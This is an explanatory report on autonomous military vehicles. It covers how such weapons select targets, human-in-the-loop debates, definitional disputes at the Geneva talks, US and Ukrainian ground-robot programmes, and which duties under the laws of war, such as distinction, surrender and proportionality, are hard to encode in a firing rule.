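# Rules for When Autonomous Military Vehicles May Kill

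## What does it mean for a military vehicle to decide whom to attack?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Mines do this, as do some missiles and ships' guns. An autonomous fighting vehicle is an armed land, air or sea vehicle that works the same way. A ground robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), is any land vehicle without a crew, whether it acts autonomously or a soldier drives it by remote control.

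Nobody approves an autonomous fighting vehicle's individual shots, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it may attack and when. This requires a decision rule, an instruction that maps what the vehicle senses to firing or holding fire. A programmer may write the rule line by line, or software may learn it from examples.

An autonomous military vehicle decides whom to attack only in a loose sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, the weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a generalised description of a target. The user decides to attack something that fits the description but cannot know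 in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, because that depends on what the sensors detect.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a ground robot guards a road at night against enemy armour. One attack, from first notice to aftermath, runs through six steps:

1. Detect: a thermal camera registers something warmer than the ground around it.
2. Classify: the warm shape is a vehicle and not a cow or a campfire.
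3. Identify: the vehicle is an enemy armoured car and not a farmer's lorry or a friendly patrol.
4. Decide: an attack here and now is lawful, within orders and worth making.
5. Fire: the gun shoots.
6. Assess: someone or something checks whether the car still moves, whether the shot hurt anyone else, and whether to shoot again.

A soldier operating a remote-controlled robot watches the video and does nearly all of this herself. Software can take over detecting, classifying and identifying without making the robot an autonomous weapon system. For example, it may draw a box around a shape and label it an armoured car while the soldier still decides whether to attack. The ICRC treats such aids, often called decision support systems, as a separate subject. The robot becomes an autonomous weapon system when the software's result also triggers the shot, and from then on a person may be absent from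 every step on the list.

The list can also be shorter. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, reduces the process to three stages: sensors produce data, a machine analyses the data, and force follows if the analysis meets certain conditions. Before firing, a soldier asks what the thing is, whose it is and whether to shoot. A machine can replace these questions with a single check of whether the sensor readings match a stored pattern. Designers may add conditions, such as requiring the robot to be inside a marked area, but the analysis need not include a separate step for weighing whether to attack. The assessment step can also be left out. A mine is destroyed when it explodes, so it cannot check the result, but a robot that can keep firing needs some rule for when to stop.

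People choose the pattern, the area and the hours of operation beforehand. Article 36 describes this as a change from attacking a "where and when" to attacking a "what". An artillery officer picks a place and a moment because she believes the target is there, whereas an officer who activates a sensor-driven weapon picks a kind of thing, and the sensor readings determine where and when each strike happens.

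### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role in an attack is usually described as being in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, so a robot that finds an armoured car waits for approval before firing. A person on the loop can only stop an attack, so the robot fires unless the person intervenes in time. When people are out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is active.

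A supervised weapon can still be an autonomous weapon system. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition, which expressly covers weapons that an operator can override. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapon systems in real time and can intervene. How useful this supervision is depends on how long the operator has to intervene. A ship's crew may have seconds to veto a shot at an incoming missile, so navies do not require anyone to approve each shot.

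The loop position describes a mode of operation, so it can change for the same vehicle between missions or during one. This makes it harder for outsiders to know how an attack was carried out. The Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack.

A military vehicle that drives itself does not necessarily choose its own targets. A ground robot may find its own way across a field and return to base while a soldier some kilometres away aims and fires its gun. Under the ICRC's definition, this robot is not an autonomous weapon system, and neither is a missile that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen. Conversely, many autonomous weapon systems cannot move at all. A buried mine attacks with less human involvement than a self-driving vehicle with a remote gunner. A vehicle described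 as "autonomous" may therefore have a gun that fires without human involvement or one that a person controls.

### From a pressure plate to a legal judgment

The crudest decision rule is a target profile alone, meaning the set of sensor features that a weapon treats as marking a target. Article 36 illustrates this with mines. In a common anti-personnel mine, any weight above about 10 kilograms compresses a spring and sets off the charge. For an anti-vehicle mine, the threshold is about 150 kilograms. Neither mine contains a computer. A soldier, a child or a goat can set off the first. Most people on foot are too light to set off the second, but both a tank and a school bus can. A designer can narrow a profile so that fewer wrong things fit it, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it.

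A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target to dive on. In some models a person selects the target, and in others the munition's own sensors do. The ICRC counts only the second kind as autonomous weapon systems. Their rule for selecting targets may be "anything emitting this radar signal". Few things other than a particular military radar will match, so the rule is far more selective than a pressure plate, but it doesn't distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a hospital.

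Since the 1970s, navies have used radar-guided close-in defence guns that fire at incoming missiles and aircraft. The hardware is much more complex than a mine's, but the rule for choosing targets is still a description of physical facts, such as an object's speed and direction. It works because few harmless things fly at a warship the way a missile does. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapon systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. A crude target profile may therefore do less harm on an empty sea than a refined one does in a town. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. If it is used on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic, the commander has to know that civilian cars also fit the profile.

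An armed ground robot's place on this range depends on how its targets are chosen. If a remote gunner chooses them, the robot needs no decision rule. If the robot identifies targets by the heat signature of one type of tank, it sits near the ship's gun, though in more cluttered surroundings. If it has to tell fighters from civilians in a street, it sits at the demanding end, because its rule must reproduce a legal judgment.

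The judgment comes from the laws of war (also called international humanitarian law), which govern conduct in armed conflict. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. The law also protects from attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its units may use force in a given mission, and are often stricter than the law.

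No sensor measures any of this directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Its legal status changes while its shape stays the same. The same problem is harder with people. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels*, Article 36 points out that a machine does not recognise a person as a human would, but only detects a pattern that its program labels a target.

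A machine-learned rule can be very complex without coming any closer to legal judgment. Moyes (2019), writing for the organization Article 36, warns that a commander may not know the actual conditions in a learned target profile. By contrast, the roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to write the law down in his ethical governor, software that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules before the weapon carries it out. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties under Article 36 to conduct a weapons review, which is a legal check of a new weapon before use. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

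### The dispute over the definition

Broadly defined, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard view", and the US Department of Defense, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. However, the news agency IANS reported in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* that the Pentagon was revising its directive on autonomous weapons in 2026.

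The main objection to the standard view is that it covers too much. It groups landmines and decades-old missile interceptors with machines that nobody has built yet. Lundgren and Wood add stranger cases, such as combat dogs and a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts messages to them. If "engage" means applying force, as it does in the ICRC's wording, the standard view excludes the chatbot but still covers landmines.

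Others reserve the term for more capable machines. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain neither had fully autonomous weapons nor intended to develop them. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition to make the denial true; the ministry has since softened the definition. They also object to a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that no such machine could lawfully enter service, because nobody could test it adequately, and so the definition settles the moral debate in advance. This objection goes too far, because the wording they quote requires only that a machine can change its internal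 states, which quite simple devices do. The ability to alter the rules by which it changes them is optional. The argument does work against any definition that requires learning in the field.

The choice of definition matters because a legal rule binds only the weapons its definition covers. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapon systems whose target profile represents people. Under the standard view, that ban would cover any sensor-triggered gun that fires at human shapes, but under a demanding definition it might cover nothing now in use. Article 36 suggests that some states fear a wide definition would cover weapons they already own. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), an account of one round of the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), reports that France and several other governments still favour a wide definition, arguing that covering a weapon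 does not amount to prohibiting it.

Delegations in those talks argued over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage", according to Varella. Some took it to mean recognising that an object fits a target profile, others to mean drawing up the profile in the first place. On the second reading, the definition would exclude any weapon whose target profile people had written, which describes most of the weapons at issue. The experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) of that December included "identify" but added that a weapon still counts when a human operator sets the target parameters. Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that insisted on it, while Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway were among those that considered it unnecessary. One argument against it was that killing is an effect of a weapon and not a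 characteristic of it.

The non-binding text that governments agreed in September 2026 covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported one rights group's complaint that the definition appeared weaker than before. Lundgren and Wood argue that it is still far too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so it covers even systems that only ever shoot at objects. The Chair's explanation, in a United Nations transcript from hours before the adoption, supports this broad reading because it bases the definition on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

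He also explained that a weapon may not meet the definition if officers themselves choose a specific group to attack, such as the column now crossing a bridge. It does meet the definition if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks of a certain type, and it finds its own targets within that class.

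## Why would a military have to write lethal rules in advance?

An army that keeps a person in the loop for every shot never has to turn its orders into a decision rule for a machine. The case for writing such rules anyway is that the person will sometimes be out of contact, too busy or too slow. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* put most of this case into one sentence, which called for more autonomy in order to save manpower, rely less on permanent high-speed communications links and shorten the time that decisions take. Applied to firing, the argument runs like this:

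1. A remotely controlled vehicle needs a link to its operator, and an enemy can jam the link.
2. Operators are scarce, so an army cannot give every armed vehicle its own.
3. An opponent whose machines fire without waiting for a person will fire first.
4. Some attacks must therefore happen without a person.
5. A machine that fires without a person follows a rule that somebody fixed earlier.
6. An army that puts no work into the rule still has a rule, only a crude one.

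The roadmap did not go this far. It concerned uncrewed systems in general, and much of what they do is flying, driving and watching.

Almost by definition, a machine that fires on its own is following a rule set earlier. The claims about links, operators and speed are factual, and a war now provides evidence on them. The weak step is concluding from those facts that some attacks must happen without a person.

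### The 2015 goal and the driving problem

The American push for uncrewed ground vehicles officially began with *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation for fiscal year 2001, which the president signed in October 2000. In it, Congress set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, later called this a congressional mandate, but the law sets only a goal. The goal is for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and the law's definitions cover remotely controlled vehicles as well as autonomous ones. It applies only to vehicles bought through a single Army programme, the Future Combat System. The provision contains nothing about who or what should choose targets.

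The Army missed the goal by a wide margin. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She added that ground robots had been useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had decided in 2003 to offer prize money for autonomous ground vehicles in support of the 2015 goal. The contest rules went beyond the law by banning remote control. In the first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered about seven and a half miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's entry won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. According to DARPA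 (2014), six of the 11 entrants finished a third race in 2007, which put vehicles among moving traffic in a mock city.

These races tested whether a vehicle could drive itself along a route, steer around obstacles and keep up a useful speed. DARPA hoped that the technology would eventually replace people in dangerous work such as supply convoys. Even though the vehicles only had to drive, DARPA staff followed each one in 2005 with a wireless emergency stop, which in effect made them people on the loop.

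DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, tackled the harder problem of driving fast across country without satellite positioning or a prepared map. According to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), the resulting software works on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and engineers can retrain it for new terrain in about a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems. In October 2025, Army engineers paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment used smaller RACER vehicles for long-range scouting in an exercise. DARPA does not describe any work on choosing targets.

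The Army's attempt to build an armed vehicle made less progress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) explains that operators in crewed vehicles were to control the robotic ones, and that the Army hoped better software might one day let one operator handle several. After a test in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think" on off-road driving. The Army reportedly halted the work in 2025, and its complaints included the cost of almost $3 million per vehicle. It has since turned to commercial self-driving software. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* announces contracts with demonstrations due in May 2026.

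A quarter of a century of American work has produced vehicles that can often find their own way, but it has barely addressed how they should choose targets. Progress on driving does not carry over to targeting, because self-driving software can steer around a boulder or a wounded man without knowing which it is. But better driving makes the targeting question harder to put off. RACER's programme manager, Stuart Young, talks of robots replacing scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. If someone mounts a gun on such a vehicle and it drives beyond its operator's reach, the gun needs either a rule for firing or an order not to fire.

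### Ukraine's robots and the people who fire them

Ukraine has the best-documented recent use of armed ground robots. Its Defence Ministry counted 7,511 missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. On most of these missions, the robots carried supplies to the front or wounded soldiers away from it. Ukrainian soldiers have also used robots in assaults, but UNITED24 Media puts the number of these assaults in the dozens.

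Some press accounts make the armed share look far larger. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reported, citing the ministry, that robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026. But the ministry's total for all missions that month was 9,072, and both figures cannot be right if most missions are supply and evacuation runs. The ministry's figure is the better guide because it comes from a regularly published monthly series.

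The best-known case is a single robot with a machine gun that Ukrainian officers say held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that it was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. At that rate, people serviced it more than twenty times. Mykola Zinkevych, an officer of the 3rd Army Corps, said that only the robot was present at the position, but that may be true only between those visits.

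Zinkevych also commanded a well-known action in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Operators drove remotely controlled robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, at a Russian position. They detonated one and held the others back to watch. The men in the trench then held up a sheet of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender, and two soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. A person watching the video could read the message, but a rule written in advance would have had to provide for a surrender made with a cardboard sign.

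In the largest and least certain of the reported assaults, the Ukrainian military is said to have sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman on 28 October 2026. Footage appeared in early November. The most careful account, Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), traces the story to Russian sources. They counted 18 robots with two disposable grenade launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight rolling bombs, and claimed that Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also says the Russian drones won. According to Defence24, by 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the number of robots or the outcome, and it was still unclear whether infantry took part.

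The available evidence points to remote control in all these cases. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Ukrainian account in Russian, credits remote control with sparing the attackers any casualties in the assault near Lyman. The same corps said that in an earlier operation in the area, operators fired the robots' grenade launchers and then detonated the robots inside Russian fortifications. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a separate ambush near Dobropillya, in which drone operators killed five Russian soldiers with three aircraft and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns.

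In a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline, the deputy commander of a Ukrainian tank battalion, callsign Afghan, said modern ground robots can move by themselves and detect the enemy, but the operator decides whether to open fire. He said many of the limits on autonomy are self-imposed, for reasons of ethics and the laws of war. In the Croatian outlet tportal's report on the same interview, he explained that a robot can misidentify a target or attack a civilian. One officer can't speak for an army, and outsiders can't inspect the control software, but none of these accounts describes a ground robot that chose its own target.

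Software is starting to help with the earlier steps of an attack. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added a system that uses several cameras, one of them thermal, to help operators detect and identify enemy soldiers at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. DevDroid is also working on robots that find their own way back when the control link fails. Later versions might drive to a location, watch an area, attack an enemy there and return after a set time, according to tportal. Such a robot would be an autonomous weapon system if no operator approved the attack.

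Ukrainian robots also lay mines, and those do go off without a person's approval.

### Do jamming, manpower and speed require a robot to fire alone?

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that most ground robots are still remotely operated, so the operator needs a constant connection, which enemy jamming can interrupt. It is less clear how bad the problem is on land. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, while 24 Канал describes their radio environment as much more difficult because of terrain and vegetation. Both claims can be true, because a hill can block a signal even without jamming.

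Armies can counter jamming while still leaving the decision to fire to a person. Noone credits the Starlink satellite network with keeping Ukrainian operators connected for far longer than ordinary radio could. 24 Канал recommends unspooling a fibre-optic cable behind the robot, alongside elements of artificial intelligence. Neither method is certain to keep working. Starlink cut off Russian military users in February 2026, which shows that a supplier can also end a link, and Noone reports that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the network. If they succeed, he writes, full autonomy might be one solution.

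A military must decide what a robot does when it loses its link, and firing is only one option. A supply robot can usually stop or turn back with little harm. But if a robot guarding a trench stops firing whenever it is jammed, the enemy can jam it and walk in. The argument from jamming is therefore strongest for fixed defence, where a commander can also mark out the area most exactly. It is much weaker for a robot on the attack, which an army can usually recall or write off. One battalion commander's view, as reported by tportal, is roughly that Ukraine can accept losing robots but not soldiers. If an army can accept losing a robot, it can also accept the robot holding its fire.

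Ukraine is short of soldiers, which explains much of its interest in robots. But a remotely controlled robot saves lives more reliably than it saves labour. The operator sees the ground through a low-mounted camera, so the team often also needs a reconnaissance drone overhead. Defence24 notes that using dozens of robots in one action increases the demands on communication and coordination. Somebody must also reload the guns and change the batteries. The robots can't do all of the infantry's work, either. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects them to struggle to hold territory, and in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* he compares them to tanks without infantry support.

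Operators spend most of their time driving and watching. If software took over those tasks, one soldier could look after several robots and still approve each shot, which is roughly what the US Army wanted from its Robotic Combat Vehicle. The shortage of operators becomes a reason for autonomous firing only when several robots meet targets at once and the soldier cannot keep up. That could happen soon if the number of robots grows as manufacturers expect. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian company that built more than 2,000 ground robots in 2025, forecasts demand for about 40,000 in 2026, with at least 10 to 15 per cent (4,000 to 6,000) of them armed, though he has a commercial interest in predicting high demand.

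**Speed.** Speed is a strong reason to write lethal rules in advance for a warship under missile attack, but ground combat offers fewer such cases. A Ukrainska Pravda (2026) report on the makers of assault robots calls speed decisive because infantry are vulnerable while they camouflage their positions, whereas a robot can open fire instantly. But that speed comes from having a gun already in place, with an operator at the controls. The defenders near Lyman reportedly stopped the 28 robots with drones of a type that pilots normally steer by onboard camera. If so, people were in control on both sides, and neither side lost because it lacked an autonomous gun.

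Speed would matter more if robots regularly fought each other. DevDroid's director, Yurii Poritskyi, expects his company's robots to meet Russian ones sooner or later. If one side's robots then fired without waiting for a person, the other side would be slower by the time its operators took to see a picture over the link, decide and press a button. Speed would then be a sound reason for a military to let its robots fire without waiting for a person, but only if its opponent had already done so.

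### What the Pentagon revised in April 2026

American military doctrine now includes the argument from speed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

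The phrase "may require" is a conditional forecast, not an order to buy or use anything. The same document warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps them responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. Separately, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

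Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future, so the two do not contradict each other. But the department can still decide which decisions count as critical. The claim about targets covers only AI, so it need not apply to older weapons such as radar-guided ship's guns, which select targets without any AI in the modern sense. And in the future the doctrine describes, people would monitor the systems, which puts them "on the loop" and not "in the loop" as the official described.

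The Pentagon is reorganising in the same direction. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if legislation does not come.

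Despite its name, the command's mission is mostly about supply. The approved wording covers building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side does. One of the first deadlines concerns career fields for robotics, so the planners evidently expect people to keep running the machines. The published passages do not cover who approves an attack. But a command that buys many uncrewed systems will run into the manpower problem sooner than any other part of the US military.

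### Could a military simply decline?

An army can choose not to use a weapon it cannot control. On this view, jamming and a shortage of operators are reasons to build better links, train more operators or use fewer armed robots, and nothing about war forces anyone to let a machine fire on its own. Ukraine is the best evidence for this. It is short of soldiers, its enemy jams its radios, and it has strong incentives to try anything that works, yet its officers say that operators still make the decision to fire. Suppliers can also refuse to let their technology be used in such weapons. Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

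The counter-reply is that an army gives up little by declining a weapon if its opponents decline it too, but may lose battles if they don't. The new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances for this reason. Noone reports that aerial drones on both sides in Ukraine are increasingly fully autonomous, though he doesn't separate drones that fly themselves from drones that pick their own targets. By this argument, Ukraine's restraint on the ground may owe as much to immature technology as to principle, and may end when the technology improves. Tollast expects that the Ukrainians are working hard on autonomy and will solve the problem at scale.

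The competitive argument has some force, but it assumes that a robot firing alone beats a robot with an operator, and the fighting on land so far gives little evidence of that. The difficulties that stopped ground robots in Ukraine were mud, batteries, enemy drones and bad reception, and firing faster would solve none of these problems. Each side can also cite the other's programme to justify its own without showing that the weapon works. Still, competition means that a government cannot count on today's restraint lasting, so it would be rash to leave the rules unwritten until they are needed.

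A military that decides not to let a robot kill without an operator still has to write a rule saying so. Suppose an operator has approved an attack on a bunker and the link fails when the robot is halfway there. The robot can carry on, stop where it is, drive home or blow itself up to avoid capture. An engineer has to choose one before the mission, and carrying on may kill someone who has arrived at the bunker since the operator last saw it. "Hold fire whenever the link is down" is easy to write and test, and it is the only rule that needs no description of a target.

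An army that wants a robot to keep firing has to describe in advance what it may fire at, and leaving a distinction out of that description also determines whom the robot shoots. For example, a gun that fires at anything warm and moving in its sector treats medics and deserters as targets, even if nobody intended that.

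## What do the laws of war ask, and which parts resist being coded?

Most of an attacker's duties under the laws of war are in Additional Protocol I, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states are still bound by its main duties through customary law, which grows out of what states do from a sense of legal obligation. The ICRC notes that customary law contains parallel rules for wars between states and for civil wars. States still disagree about how far the treaty's details apply under customary law.

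These duties fall on people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees" of this law. A robot can therefore neither obey the law nor break it. Coding a duty means writing a decision rule that limits the robot's attacks to those the officer who activates it could lawfully have ordered. Some duties are much harder to code than others.

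### What a map can settle

The rule protecting hospitals is about the easiest to code. Article 12 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977) bans attacks on medical units. A programmer can implement this with coordinates alone, by setting a no-fire zone around each hospital and blocking any shot at a target inside it.

Even this near-rule has an exception. Under Article 13, a civilian hospital loses its special protection only after three things have happened in order:

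1. Someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian work, such as firing mortars from the car park.
2. The other side gives a warning, with a reasonable time limit whenever that is appropriate.
3. The hospital's users ignore the warning.

An attacker who gets this far must still confirm that the target is a military objective and weigh the expected harm to patients and staff.

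Article 13 also lists things that do not count as harmful acts. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the building. Rifles taken from the wounded may still be inside, and soldiers may be there for treatment. So camera footage of armed men in uniform entering a hospital is not enough to show that it has lost its protection, because that depends on why they went in, which the camera does not record.

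The programmer can leave the exception out, so that the robot never fires into the zone. This is lawful because the exception permits an attack but doesn't require one. If mortar fire comes from the hospital, a person can decide how to respond. The map is the weak point, because the law also protects hospitals that nobody has reported and ambulances, which move. Article 12 only invites each side to tell the other where its medical units are.

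A programmer can also mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations on a map. Article 56 generally bans attacks on them that may release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The programmer can leave out its exceptions too, which depend on whether the site gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations.

### Distinction: what a thing is for and what a person is doing

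Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

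A tank passes the first test by its nature, so a target profile for one type of tank can settle much of the legal question. The tank can still fail the second test, for instance if its crew has abandoned it and nobody can repair it. A house is harder to classify because it becomes a military objective when a machine-gunner fires from the window and may stop being one when he leaves. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is not.

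Under Article 50 of the treaty, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain similar groups is a civilian, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as one. Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, so in theory a robot could look for a uniform. But the same article lets fighters who cannot do this keep their combatant status if they carry their arms openly at certain times. Their weapons are then the only visible sign that they are combatants, and civilians in a war zone carry weapons too.

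Civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Article 51, which does not define the phrase. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) followed five meetings over five years, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, who did not all agree. It proposes three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

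- **Harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct cause.** The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Link to the war.** The act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

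A shopkeeper who fires at looters is armed and dangerous, but he fails the third test because he is not helping either side. A baker who supplies an army helps it, but too indirectly to pass the second test. None of the tests depends on how a person looks, and the third depends on the purpose of the act.

Timing adds another difficulty. In the ICRC's reading, participation includes preparing for the act, travelling to it and returning from it, and the civilian regains protection afterwards. Members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function can be attacked for as long as they hold that function. So if two farmers are asleep in neighbouring houses, one may be a lawful target and the other not, because the first has a continuing combat role in an armed group and the second joined in once last month.

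The ICRC's guidance on direct participation does not bind states, and the United States has its own approach. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's reading with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. His title suggests that the difference is between weighing everything known about a person and applying a fixed set of tests. An engineer would have to choose between these approaches before coding direct participation.

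The presumption of civilian status looks easier to code, since software can hold fire whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. But the treaty gives no threshold, and a classifier's confidence is not the same as doubt under Article 50. A classifier can give a 99 per cent probability that an object is a rifle without assessing whether the person holding it is a civilian.

Article 51 also bans attacks not directed at a specific military objective. This ban matters more for autonomous weapon systems than for rifles, because a commander who activates such a system does not know exactly what it will strike. Her best argument that she complied is that she directed the attack at a narrow class of objects in a place where every such object is a military objective. That argument gets weaker as the class and the place get larger.

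### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*. A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. He must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape.

The treaty does not list the gestures that count as surrender. Raised hands and a white flag are conventional, but the two Russian soldiers who surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025 used a sheet of cardboard, and a man with a broken arm may be able to raise only one hand. An engineer can give a robot a list of known signals, and each one will prevent some unlawful killings. But the duty covers any clear expression of surrender, including one that nobody has used before.

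Recognizing the wounded is difficult in the same way. A man lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and a wounded man who keeps firing is not protected from attack. Enemies may also fake surrender or injury. Article 37 forbids doing this to kill, injure or capture an opponent, but an army that expects such tricks will be reluctant to field a robot that stops shooting whenever someone lies down.

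Article 41 protects a person who is recognised as *hors de combat* and also one who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. An officer who sends a robot where people are likely to surrender therefore cannot excuse a killing merely because the robot had no means of detecting surrender. Defenders of such a robot can reply that artillery shells don't detect surrender either, and that armies fire them lawfully every day. The comparison is fair for a distant bombardment but much less fair for a robot twenty metres from a trench, because soldiers facing an enemy at that distance normally have someone to surrender to. Article 40 also forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

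### Proportionality has no common unit

Article 51 bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". One side of the comparison contains deaths, injuries and damaged buildings. The other contains such things as a captured crossroads or an hour's delay for an enemy column. No exchange rate connects them, and the treaty does not supply one. (Arkin's ethical governor uses a table for this step.)

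The military advantage of an attack also depends on plans that can't be seen from the battlefield. Suppose two identical tanks stand in two identical villages. One blocks the only bridge that a brigade must cross tonight, while the other has no fuel and is 40 kilometres from any fighting. A robot's sensors would give the same readings for both. To weigh the two attacks differently, the robot would need a current picture of the whole operation, and somebody would have to tell it how many civilian deaths clearing the bridge would justify.

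Lawyers and courts resolve this by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, rather than by finding the correct answer. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Because the test depends on expected casualties, a strike may be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills many people, or unlawful if it was reckless but happened to kill nobody.

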